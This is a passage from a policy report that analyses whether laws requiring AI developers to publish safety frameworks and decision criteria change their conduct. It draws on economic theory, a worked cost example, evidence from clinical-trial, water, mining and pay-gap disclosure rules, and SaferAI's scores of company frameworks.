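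Companies may therefore have reasons besides evasion to publish vague criteria. When a company's interests differ from the public's, readers may have no reason to believe a precise promise more than a vague one, unless lying would harm the company. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other.

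When outsiders can verify what developers disclose, developers can end up revealing a great deal even if no rule requires it. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 90, 60 and 30 per cent of dangerous requests in an outside test. The developer with the best result publishes it. Readers now expect the other two to average 45 per cent, so the developer with 60 looks better if it publishes too. Everyone can then infer that the last developer's safeguard did badly. This reasoning works only if readers know that each developer has a result and treat silence as a bad sign. A developer that never ran the test, or ran it in secret, can stay silent more safely.

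A truthfulness duty puts a developer somewhere between these two ends, since it makes lying risky but still possible. The duty is less effective for criteria than for test results, because a test result is a fact the developer already knows, while a criterion is a promise about later conduct. Executives may mean the promise when they publish it and regret it months later, when a rival is about to launch.

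### Audience costs

A promise can become credible if making it in public means the person who made it would lose more by breaking it. James Fearon made this argument about international crises in 1994. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home, and loses more support than one who never made the threat. The other country can see this, so it takes the threat more seriously. Fearon called the loss an audience cost and expected it to be higher in democracies, where voters can remove their leaders.

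An AI developer also has audiences, mainly its staff, customers, investors and board. If it publishes the rule about X and Y and then breaks it, some of them may punish it more than they would have for the same release without a rule. But an audience that likes the result may not mind the inconsistency. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) raised this objection to Fearon's theory, arguing that leaders seldom make threats they cannot back out of and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement.

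### How a disclosure has to travel

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe how disclosure can change what an organisation does. Users have to notice the information, understand it and change their behaviour because of it. The organisation then has to notice their reaction and change its own conduct in response. If any of these steps fails, even accurate disclosure achieves nothing.

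In the example, a business customer would have to read the framework, work out that nobody tested Y, and threaten to buy elsewhere. The developer would have to connect the threat to Y rather than to its prices, and decide that testing was the cheapest response. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fung and his co-authors on 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosure often fails or backfires because the information is poor or disclosers find loopholes.

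The sequence probably works best when the reader is also the person at risk, as when a diner checks a restaurant's hygiene rating. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may not be its customers.

### A worked example

These theories can be expressed as a calculation. Suppose the developer would gain G by releasing its model now instead of waiting for the test of Y. Let p be the chance that people with leverage over the developer recognise that the release departs from its criterion, and L the loss they would then impose. The developer departs from its criterion if G is greater than p times L.

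In this invented example, the gain is $100 million, and a recognised departure costs $150 million in lost customers, staff and goodwill. If the developer first amends its rule to remove the test, everyone can see the change, so p is 1. But the loss is only $40 million, because the developer has followed its current rule and can present the change as a considered revision.

| Criterion | Chance of recognition (p) | Loss if recognised (L) | Expected cost (p × L) | What the developer does |
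|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 0.2 | $150m | $30m | Releases |
| Published but vague | 0.4 | $150m | $60m | Releases |
| Published and precise | 0.8 | $150m | $120m | Waits, if it cannot amend the rule |
| Published and precise, amended first | 1 | $40m | $40m | Amends the rule and releases |

With these figures, the developer waits only if the chance of recognition exceeds G/L, or two-thirds. A vague criterion doubles the expected loss from departing but doesn't change the decision, while a precise one does change it, as long as no one at the company suggests amending the criterion.

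Publishing the criterion in precise terms, rather than keeping it secret, prevents departures worth between $30 million and $120 million to the developer. The developer would have waited anyway if departing were worth less than that, and publication would not stop it if departing were worth more. If the developer can amend the criterion at a cost of $40 million, publication prevents only departures worth between $30 million and $40 million.

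California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would barely change these results. It raises the expected cost of breaking the precise rule from $120 million to at most $121 million. Even if a court accepted that the company had breached the vague criterion, the fine would have to exceed $100 million for that criterion to constrain the company. No fine would apply under the amended rule, because the company has not broken it. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* similarly suggests that SB 53's penalty may prove trivial for companies of this size.

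Legal action could still matter by revealing facts and lending authority to an accusation. If an official finding doubled the loss from a recognised departure to $300 million, the expected cost of departing from the vague criterion would be $120 million, and the developer would wait. The European Union's maximum fine is also on a different scale, at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

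### What would overturn the result

The model assumes the company knows all three figures, treats an uncertain loss as equal to its average, and decides only once. It also assumes the company gives no weight to the harm its AI model might do. An executive who thought an untested Y could lead to a serious attack might wait regardless of the rule, and the criterion would then make little difference.

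The size of the gain matters most. If an early launch were worth $200 million, the precise rule would not deter it even if everyone were certain to recognise the departure, because the developer would lose only $150 million. Publication without enforcement is therefore weakest when competition is most intense. At the other extreme, if a recognised departure would cost $600 million, the developer would wait even if its criterion were unpublished.

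Precision also helps less if outsiders cannot learn the facts. To recognize a violation, they must find out what happened and see that it conflicts with the rule. Suppose the rule is perfectly clear, but there is only an even chance that anyone outside learns that the model scored above X with Y untested. Then p is 0.5, the expected cost falls to $75 million, and the developer releases the model. Verification could restore the constraint without changing the rule.

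Readers could deter a developer from openly amending a rule to weaken it if their reaction raised the developer's loss from $40 million to more than $100 million. Requiring advance notice of changes could raise that loss by giving critics time to respond, and would also close SB 53's 30-day gap. The delay would also reduce the gain from an early release, since a rival might launch first.

### Three predictions

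The first prediction is that publication rewards vagueness. Suppose a developer drafting its framework expects a one-in-four chance that a criterion will later conflict with a $100 million gain, and that it could not amend the criterion in time. It would then depart from a vaguely worded criterion and keep $40 million after the expected loss, but would wait and keep nothing if the wording were precise. Precision therefore costs it $10 million on average, and the developer will choose it only if a firm promise earns at least that much in trust. Stelling and colleagues' finding that most frameworks hedge on steps like pausing fits this prediction, although legal caution could also explain it.

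The developer will probably also prefer to revise a rule rather than openly break it. If so, outsiders will see frameworks change shortly before launches, and companies will seldom admit to a breach. An early revision that tightened the rule, or one made when no launch was near, would not fit this pattern.

Vague wording and later revision are partly substitutes as ways for a developer to avoid being bound by its published criteria. If amending a precise rule would cost a developer $40 million and vague wording would cost it $60 million, it has little reason to be vague. A law that made amendment slow and embarrassing but set no minimum standard for content would give developers a stronger reason to write vague criteria from the start. A legislature that restricts revision should probably restrict vagueness too, and vice versa.

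The third prediction is that a duty to publish may deter strict criteria. A company may keep a strict internal rule as a sensible default because it can drop the rule at an expected cost of $30 million. If it must publish the rule and cannot amend it, each launch the rule blocks costs it the $70 million it would have kept by dropping the rule. The average cost is $35 million per model if half its models reach the rule's threshold, but $7 million if only one in ten does. The company can therefore avoid most of the cost by raising the threshold before publication.

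### Why the model may be too pessimistic

The developer in this calculation is a single decision-maker, but people in a real company argue, and publication can affect which arguments they use. The political theorist Jon Elster described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which he meant that people speaking in public find it hard to justify a choice by their own interests alone. An executive who wants to skip the test of Y has to explain how this fits the company's published policy to colleagues who may have helped write it. The effect is weaker if a few people can make the decision in private.

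Staff may be the most important audience, because the company needs them and they often know what happened without a leak. Some may have joined because of the published criteria and would treat a weaker rule as a broken promise. If amending the rule also caused resignations that cost the company $70 million, the total cost would be $110 million and the developer would wait. Employees could react the same way to an internal rule, but a published one gives them something to cite when they object or leave. They have less leverage if the company can easily replace them or if they own shares that will rise with the launch.

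Published criteria also let people compare companies. If one developer has a vague rule about a safeguard and a rival has a precise one, customers can ask why, and may draw conclusions from the vagueness as they would from a missing test result. This could reward precision. But comparison could also encourage vagueness. If most companies hedge, none of them looks unusual, and after one has weakened its rule, the next will probably face less criticism for doing the same.

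A broken rule can also become evidence for a stricter law. Suppose that openly weakening the criterion made legislation five percentage points more likely, and that the legislation would cost the developer $2 billion. That adds $100 million to the expected cost of amending the criterion, which is enough to make the developer wait. But a new law would also bind its rivals, so the competitive damage might be much smaller than the $2 billion suggests. A developer that favoured regulation might not count the law as a loss at all.

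These four effects could matter more than any fine in the American statutes. They are hard to predict from theory because they depend on how many employees, customers and legislators care enough to act.

### The wider case against disclosure

Other critics doubt that mandatory disclosure changes much in any field. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws send them. This is a strong objection to a law that expects ordinary users to read safety frameworks. It is weaker if the readers are journalists, researchers and rival developers, since a few experts can notice a missing test on everyone's behalf. But experts mainly make a breach more likely to be noticed, and the developer's resulting loss still depends on people who may never read what the experts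 write.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) criticised transparency as a way of governing algorithms. They argued that seeing inside a system does not mean understanding it, and that people who see wrongdoing but have no power to stop it may only become more cynical. Criteria are easier to understand than the workings of a model, because they concern a decision that people made. The point about power is harder to answer, because if the public grows used to broken rules, the loss from each new departure will fall. In the worked example, if that loss fell from $150 million to $120 million, the expected cost of breaking the precise rule would drop to $96 million, and the rule would no longer bind.

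Shen and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of AI disclosure laws, though they focus on training data. The first of the three gaps they identify is between a law's aims and the information it requires. For instance, a law meant to show whether developers follow their criteria should require the rule, the relevant test result and the name of whoever checked it. The second gap is between what companies must disclose and any means of ensuring that it is accurate. This gap is especially wide for training data, because outsiders can hardly tell from a finished model what data it was trained on, but a test used to apply a developer's criteria would leave records and witnesses.

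The worked example illustrates the third gap, between disclosure and actual changes in behaviour, and better drafting can close only part of it. Shen and colleagues also cite Monika Zalnieriute's warning about "transparency-washing", in which disclosure gives the illusion of substantive change. Legislators might then feel that they had dealt with AI risk and put off a stronger law, contrary to the hope that published failures will lead to one. Shen and colleagues still want to repair transparency policy rather than abandon it.

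Stanford Law School goes further and argues that disclosure constrains conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. It cites the 2008 financial crash, continuing environmental damage and obesity as problems that disclosure did not prevent. These examples show that disclosure was insufficient, but showing that it had no effect would require a comparison with similar places or periods without it. The analysis also omits SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks, which makes the act look more like a pure disclosure law than it is.

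Cofone and Strandburg (2026) offer a reply to the critics in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They write mainly about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and treat the companies behind them as agents of the public. An agent may put its own interests ahead of the public's, and disclosure is one of the main ways to detect this. Companies may be sincere when they claim that secrecy protects trade secrets or stops people from gaming the system, but such claims can also hide a self-serving choice. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that companies should not decide alone what to disclose.

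They propose releasing information in stages. A company first publishes low-risk facts, such as error rates, and a worrying pattern triggers a demand for more. An AI developer could likewise publish how many of its releases departed from a criterion, and explain the details if the number was high. This would spare most readers the long documents that Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain about. But it would also require somebody with the power to demand the explanation, which a law without enforcement doesn't provide.

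## Measured effects of disclosure laws in other fields

Some disclosure laws have reduced violations at water utilities and injuries in mines, while others have mostly produced late filings and stock phrases. Researchers have measured many of these effects, and their results partly test the theory that exposure hurts organisations that break their promises. Nearly all the laws they studied carry a penalty, but officials often don't impose it, so it matters whether the penalty was used as well as what the law allowed.

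### Late results from clinical trials

Clinical trial registration is the closest parallel to published decision criteria. Before a trial starts, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. Without that record, they could later pick whichever result looked best, much as a developer with no published threshold could decide that any test score was good enough.

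A 2007 US law requires the organisation responsible for a clinical trial, called the sponsor, to post the results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. For most trials, the deadline is one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9 per cent of them on time and 63.8 per cent at all. They estimated that the government could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no public record that the FDA had fined anyone or taken any other enforcement action under the rules.

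The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many sponsors would have reported without the law. Reporting rose sharply as each trial's deadline approached, which suggests that the duty had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* offers a rough contrast. Nearly all the trials in that study fell outside the American law, and only 1.6 per cent had posted results in line with World Health Organization best practice. But British researchers had less reason to use an American registry, and some may have published elsewhere, so the law explains only part of the gap.

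Capacity also mattered. In the American data, the sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of reporting on time as the smallest sponsors, after adjustment for other differences. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government's own trials did worst, at 31.4 per cent. A large AI developer has plenty of lawyers, so it will probably publish a framework by the deadline. The trial record is more worrying for duties that fall due after the organisation has got what it wanted, such as reporting whether it followed its own rule.

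Public exposure did not clearly make up for the lack of fines. DeVito and colleagues run a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and they tracked compliance monthly from March 2018. Compliance stopped improving after July of that year. Because the site covers every sponsor, there is no comparison group to show how much worse compliance would have been without it. The site was still running in November 2026 because, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the FDA does not publicly track compliance itself.

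### What the FDA has done since

The FDA began sending formal notices of noncompliance in 2021. In July 2026, the agency's list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed eight notices and no fines. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* confirmed in April that the agency had not yet collected a penalty. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more companies received letters in October.

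Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose fines and to publish the warnings that come before a formal notice. According to the FDA's reply (2024), the group argued that publicity might make enforcement more effective. The FDA agreed to publish the warnings but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

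In March 2026 the FDA went further and wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It said that 29.6 per cent of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. This figure and the 36 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019 may describe quite different sets of studies, because the FDA did not state which years it had examined and a court ruling in 2020 had extended the reporting duty to older trials.

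Individual notices seem to work much better than the general threat of a fine. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first notice, had published its results behind a paywall in 2019 but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened to fine it. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed its main test, posted its results within the 30 days the agency allowed. These are only two cases, and the agency chose which companies to pursue. But they suggest that a fine can change a company's behaviour even if no one pays it, as long as the company believes an official is looking at its file.

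California's attorney general has an easier monitoring job than the FDA, which has to watch thousands of sponsors. SB 53's main duties cover a handful of companies, so one official could read every framework and write to each developer about every release.

Sponsors are also more likely to finish their studies when they need the regulator's goodwill. RAPS's *Study*, a trade report from July 2026, summarises research on the further studies that the FDA attaches to drug approvals. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. The comparison with AI developers is loose, since these companies had a drug on the market to protect, but a developer that wanted government contracts or permission to launch would be in a similar position.

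### Trials that changed their own criteria

Posting results on time is a publication duty, while reporting the promised outcomes is closer to adherence. In 2015, the COMPare project tested whether researchers did the latter in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, by comparing each article with the plan the researchers had recorded before the trial began (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*).

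They used CONSORT, a reporting guideline. The organisation behind it listed all five journals as endorsing it. CONSORT works like a comply-or-explain rule. Researchers may change their outcomes after a trial starts, but they must declare the change in the article and give reasons. Neither the guideline nor the journals penalise researchers who fail to declare a change.

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials, or 87 per cent, broke the guideline. Researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of the main outcomes they had promised and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial. The most relevant result for a comply-or-explain rule is that they declared only 13.7 per cent of all the outcomes they added, although an explanation would have taken only a sentence or two.

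The project team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* put its two letters online and formally corrected one trial. An editor at *The New England Journal* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". The journal also suggested that any interested reader could compare an article with its registered plan. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

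In a second COMPare paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed how the trial researchers responded. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, a high rate given that they had no obligation to answer. But nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some teams thought they could choose their outcomes after the trial had started, as long as they did so before looking at the data. Others replied that they had not meant to manipulate anything, that the main result still stood, or that trials are difficult to run. An AI company that had skipped the outside test of safeguard Y could give any of these replies just as sincerely.

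COMPare covers a small sample and judges the replies to its own letters. It also counts every undeclared change as a breach, however trivial, because a reader who sees only the final article cannot tell a trivial change from a convenient one.

Journals whose articles more often had a public plan from before the trial also reported main outcomes more accurately. *The New England Journal* had such plans for 86 per cent of its articles and reported 96 per cent of main outcomes correctly. *JAMA* came second on both measures and *The Lancet* third. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* had no such plans and the lowest accuracy. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five journals and the *BMJ* contributed only three trials. Where no plan was public, the team also had to rely on shorter registry entries, which may have produced more mismatches. Still, the pattern fits the idea that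 people keep more closely to a promise when the full original is easy to find, and it supports requiring developers to keep old versions of their frameworks online.

### Water, mines and pay

The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from American drinking water suppliers. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required local suppliers to give customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of health standards. Larger suppliers had to mail it to every customer, but smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) used this difference to study violations at 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

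The standards were already law and regulators could penalise suppliers for breaking them, so the reports added publicity to existing enforcement. The main weakness of the evidence is that large suppliers may have improved for other reasons in the same years. Suppliers can also partly control whether they record a violation. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found that some Massachusetts systems avoided violating a rule on bacteria by taking extra samples, which lowered the share of bad ones. AI developers also run many of their own tests, and could repeat a borderline one until the score fell below X.

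Mine safety gives a cleaner test of publicity alone, because anyone could already look up mines' safety records on the regulator's website. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has also required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include the records of the American mines they own. Hans Christensen and his co-authors (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, before and after the change. They found that safety citations fell by 11 per cent, injuries by 13 per cent and output per worker by about 0.9 per cent, with signs that the stock market contributed to the effect.

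As with water, inspectors enforced the underlying rules throughout. In April 2010, three months before the act passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, owned by a listed company, killed 29 people. Investors and inspectors might therefore have put more pressure on listed mining companies even without the act. Christensen and his co-authors tested for this and concluded that the wider circulation of the records was the more likely cause.

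The mine result is encouraging for AI in one respect, because it shows that pressure can come from people other than the victims. Miners bore the injuries, but investors supplied the pressure. Investors had a financial reason to care, since a dangerous mine risks fines, closure and lawsuits. They would have less reason to care about a skipped AI test if a resulting attack cost the developer little.

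In both cases the published record described breaches of standards that somebody else had set. Britain's rules on gender pay, by contrast, set no target. Since 2017 employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. They can face legal action for failing to report, but the reporting rules do not penalize a large gap. Jack Blundell (2021) compared employers on either side of the size threshold and found that reporting narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points at the employers it covered.

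Pay reporting is therefore one of the few cases where publishing a figure seems to have changed conduct without a legal limit on the figure itself, although a separate law does forbid unequal pay for equal work. The gap narrowed mainly because men's pay was lower than it would otherwise have been, rather than because women's pay rose. This was the cheapest way for employers to improve the published figure. A developer judged on how many of its releases depart from its criteria could similarly improve its figure by loosening the criteria.

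### A famous result that did not hold up

For years, restaurant hygiene grading was the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade, based on their inspection score, to display near the entrance. Inspectors could already close dangerous kitchens, so here too disclosure was added to existing enforcement. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

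Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last of these findings, the fall in illness, using more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that it did not hold up. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles would have dropped afterwards in any case. When the researchers applied the same test to other counties in the region, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

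Ho and his co-authors did not prove that the restaurant grades were useless, nor did they set out to refute every part of the earlier paper. Restaurants may well have become cleaner. But the rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because inspectors might have become more generous once losing a point could mean losing an A. The episode shows the need for caution in evaluating any law that follows a disaster, as disclosure laws often do.

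### Duties to explain

SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain their decisions, which is harder than publishing a number. Britain has long required similar explanations from listed companies. Its corporate governance code sets standards for their boards, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive, and companies must comply or explain why they haven't. The listing rules require a statement on compliance, so the regulator could act against a company that published nothing, but it is up to shareholders to judge a company's reasons for not complying, and they can vote against the directors.

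Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) read the statements of 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and some gave none. The study has no comparison group of companies outside the code, so investors' general preferences could account for the rise in compliance. Rating an explanation also always involves some judgement.

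A related paper by Arcot and Bruno, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, gives a reason to keep letting companies depart from the code. Companies that departed because of genuine circumstances outperformed all the others, including those that followed every provision. This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to write a convincing explanation. Still, it suggests that a careful reader could have used the explanations to tell good departures from lazy ones.

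Companies do not write the code they report against, but AI developers write their own frameworks. A company that wants to report full compliance has to change its board, while a developer could change its framework instead, so the rising compliance in the British data is no guide to what SB 53 would produce. The finding about explanations applies better to AI developers. If listed companies offered boilerplate to shareholders who could dismiss their directors, developers will probably offer it to the public, which has no such power.

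Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. A business may lawfully state that it has taken no steps. The act suggests topics but does not require them. The section's only sanction is a court order to publish, which a minister can request.

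A 2019 independent review for the government, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that over a third of the businesses covered were not complying. It attributed both the missing statements and the poor quality of many others to the lack of enforcement and penalties, and to confusion over what businesses had to report. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation, put non-compliance at 40 per cent in 2021 and reported that the government had never obtained an injunction. Both figures are estimates, because no official list showed which businesses the section covered, and they concern only the statements themselves. Nobody has a reliable count of forced labour in British supply chains, so researchers cannot tell whether the statements reduced it.

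The conflict minerals rule requires companies to report information they don't have. Since 2014, companies that file with the SEC have had to report on where these minerals come from. A court struck down a phrase the rule made companies use, but left most of the reporting duty in place. A false filing could bring liability under securities law. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the report.

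Yong Kim and Gerald Davis (2016) examined the first year's filings, from more than 1,300 companies. Nearly 80 per cent said they could not determine where their minerals came from, and only 1 per cent could certify beyond reasonable doubt that their minerals were conflict-free. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Fighting there has many causes, so the effect of a reporting rule would be very hard to isolate. But the finding puts the burden of proof on those who think the reports help.

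Under guidance the SEC issued in 2014, the minerals rule required a company to get an independent audit of its report only if it chose to describe a product as "DRC conflict free". Saying that the origin was undetermined was easier and cheaper, and very few companies described their products as conflict free. Illinois's audit requirement avoids this problem because it applies to every large frontier AI developer, whatever its framework promises.

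### The conditions for an effect

In each successful case, the law required disclosure of a measure with a fixed definition, readers could compare many similar organisations, and someone with leverage saw the information and had a reason to use it.

| Field | Fixed measure | Similar organisations to compare | Who could react | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Violations of legal limits | Hundreds in one state | Customers, voters, regulators | Fewer violations |
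| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Many mines | Investors, regulators | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Gender pay | Pay gap by a set formula | Thousands of employers | Staff, applicants, press | Smaller gap, mainly through men's pay |
| Restaurant hygiene | Inspection score | Thousands | Diners, regulators | Higher scores; fall in illness not established |
| Trial results | Date of posting | Thousands of trials | The FDA, which rarely acted | 40.9 per cent on time in 2019 |
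| Trial outcomes | Match with the registered plan | Many trials | Journals, which mostly declined to | Most changes undeclared |
| UK governance code | Compliance only, not quality of reasons | Hundreds of listed companies | Shareholders | More compliance, many stock explanations |
| Modern slavery | None | Difficult, since statements vary | Customers, investors | Unknown |
| Conflict minerals | Origin, which most could not trace | Difficult for the same reason | Customers, investors | No sign of less violence |

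The two rows on clinical trials matter most for the argument about enforcement. A trial's plan and deadline are public, and thousands of other trials are available for comparison, but this information lacked an audience that acted on it. Patients rarely read registries, the FDA had other priorities, and the editors who could have insisted on corrections had published the articles themselves. When the FDA did write to a company by name, the results appeared. This supports the view that publication works when a specific reader has leverage and uses it, and that availability to the general public is a poor substitute.

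Restaurants met all three conditions, yet the evidence of better health did not hold up on closer inspection. The conditions therefore do not guarantee that disclosure reduces harm, even where it changes a score. Nine cases, chosen partly because they are well known, also cannot establish a rule. Economists may find it easier to publish a striking effect than a null result, which would make disclosure look more effective in the literature than it is.

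The two largest measured gains in safety were in water and mines, where a regulator was already enforcing a standard. Disclosure made a breach of that standard more embarrassing and perhaps more expensive. The weakest documents were produced under laws, such as those on slavery, that mostly required organisations to describe their policies without holding those policies to an enforced standard. A law that only required AI developers to publish a safety framework would belong in this second group. SB 53 falls between the two groups because it lets developers set their own standard but penalises them for breaking it.

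Careful drafting could make a law on AI developers more likely to have the effects measured in other fields. The law could require each developer to publish, in a common format, how many releases in the past year met its criteria, how many did not, and how many of the tests outsiders had run. It should also fix the definition of a departure for the year, so that a company could not improve its figures by rewriting its rules mid-year. These provisions would create a consistent measure but would not ensure that anyone used it.

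### Why the numbers do not transfer

Nobody can predict a similar fall in reckless AI releases from the 13 per cent fall in mining injuries, because there are too few AI developers and too few decisions. Suppose ten developers each make six major release decisions a year and depart from their criteria in 10 per cent of them, an average of six departures a year. A new law that prevented a third of these would reduce the average to four. But even if the law did nothing, chance alone would produce four or fewer departures in about 27 per cent of years. A researcher who saw the fall would need many years of data to tell the two explanations apart, and by then the models, the tests and the companies would all have changed.

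A comparison group would help measure the effects of AI disclosure laws, but there is almost none. Christensen and his co-authors could compare against mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. SB 53 covers nearly every American company that makes a frontier model and earns substantial revenue, and the companies it leaves out differ in ways that matter for a comparison, such as their size and customers. Companies based elsewhere face different laws and markets. The laws in California, New York and Illinois take effect on different dates, but this helps little because a developer normally has one framework for all three states.

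Other events will also make the effects of disclosure laws hard to isolate, as the salmonella outbreak did. If developers follow their criteria more closely in 2027, the shock of the Hugging Face breach in 2026 would explain the change at least as well as the RAISE Act, which will have just taken effect.

The studies also measure averages over frequent, mostly modest failures. A water supplier that fixes its cheapest problems first can cut violations by a third while leaving its most expensive problem unfixed. The same behaviour at an AI company would produce better paperwork and fewer small departures from its criteria, but outsiders would learn little about whether the company would follow them for a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The criteria exist for such launches, and no study of water, mines or restaurants covered an organisation under comparable temptation.

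Finally, water customers drink the water and vote in local elections, whereas people harmed by a frontier model may have no connection with its developer. Investors or staff might act on their behalf, as investors seem to have done for miners, but an inspectorate counted miners' injuries every year. If no AI catastrophe occurs, there will be no comparable injuries to count. Researchers studying whether a publication duty works will therefore probably learn more by reconstructing individual release decisions than by waiting for statistics.

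## Studies that score what AI developers have published

Several groups have scored or graded AI developers' published policies against a checklist, because nobody can yet measure whether publication duties make AI releases safer. This method can show whether a document contains a criterion, how specific it is and whether a later version weakened it, but not whether the developer followed the criterion. Most of the documents scored so far date from before California's duty to publish began in January 2026, so the results mainly describe voluntary publication.

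### How SaferAI scores a framework

In the most detailed study, from SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in October 2025. All twelve had promised at the Seoul summit or later to publish a framework. Six other companies that made the same promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, so the study covers only companies that kept the promise.

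The study uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each. It gets 0 if the company never mentions the subject, 50 if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 if the treatment could hardly be better. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". No company scored above 10 per cent on the criterion for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, for example that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round them succeed.

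The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these groups, for an average of 34 per cent, the highest in the study. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave a total of 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, though, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that a company failed.

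Weighting the groups equally affects the ranking. If governance counted half as much as the other groups, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33 per cent to 32.

Risk analysis and evaluation is the group closest to decision criteria, since it covers thresholds, the safeguards they trigger and what happens if those safeguards fall short. The industry also scores lowest on it. OpenAI had the top score, at 28 per cent, and the composite was 39 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas good methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet. That would excuse some vague thresholds, but not a vague promise to pause, since making that promise specific requires no new science.

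### What makes the criteria hard to use

No company stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. xAI came closest by quantifying severity, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it did not set a probability threshold for such an attack. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Most companies set their capability thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift", so two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same test result and both claim to have followed their frameworks.

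No company scored above 50 per cent on stopping development when safeguards prove inadequate. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This wording lets the company decide whether the risks meet that description and how to respond. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its highest capability level was firmer, but did not cover withdrawing a model it had already released.

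Several thresholds depend on competitors. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's reckless release could return an unchanged Meta model to below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

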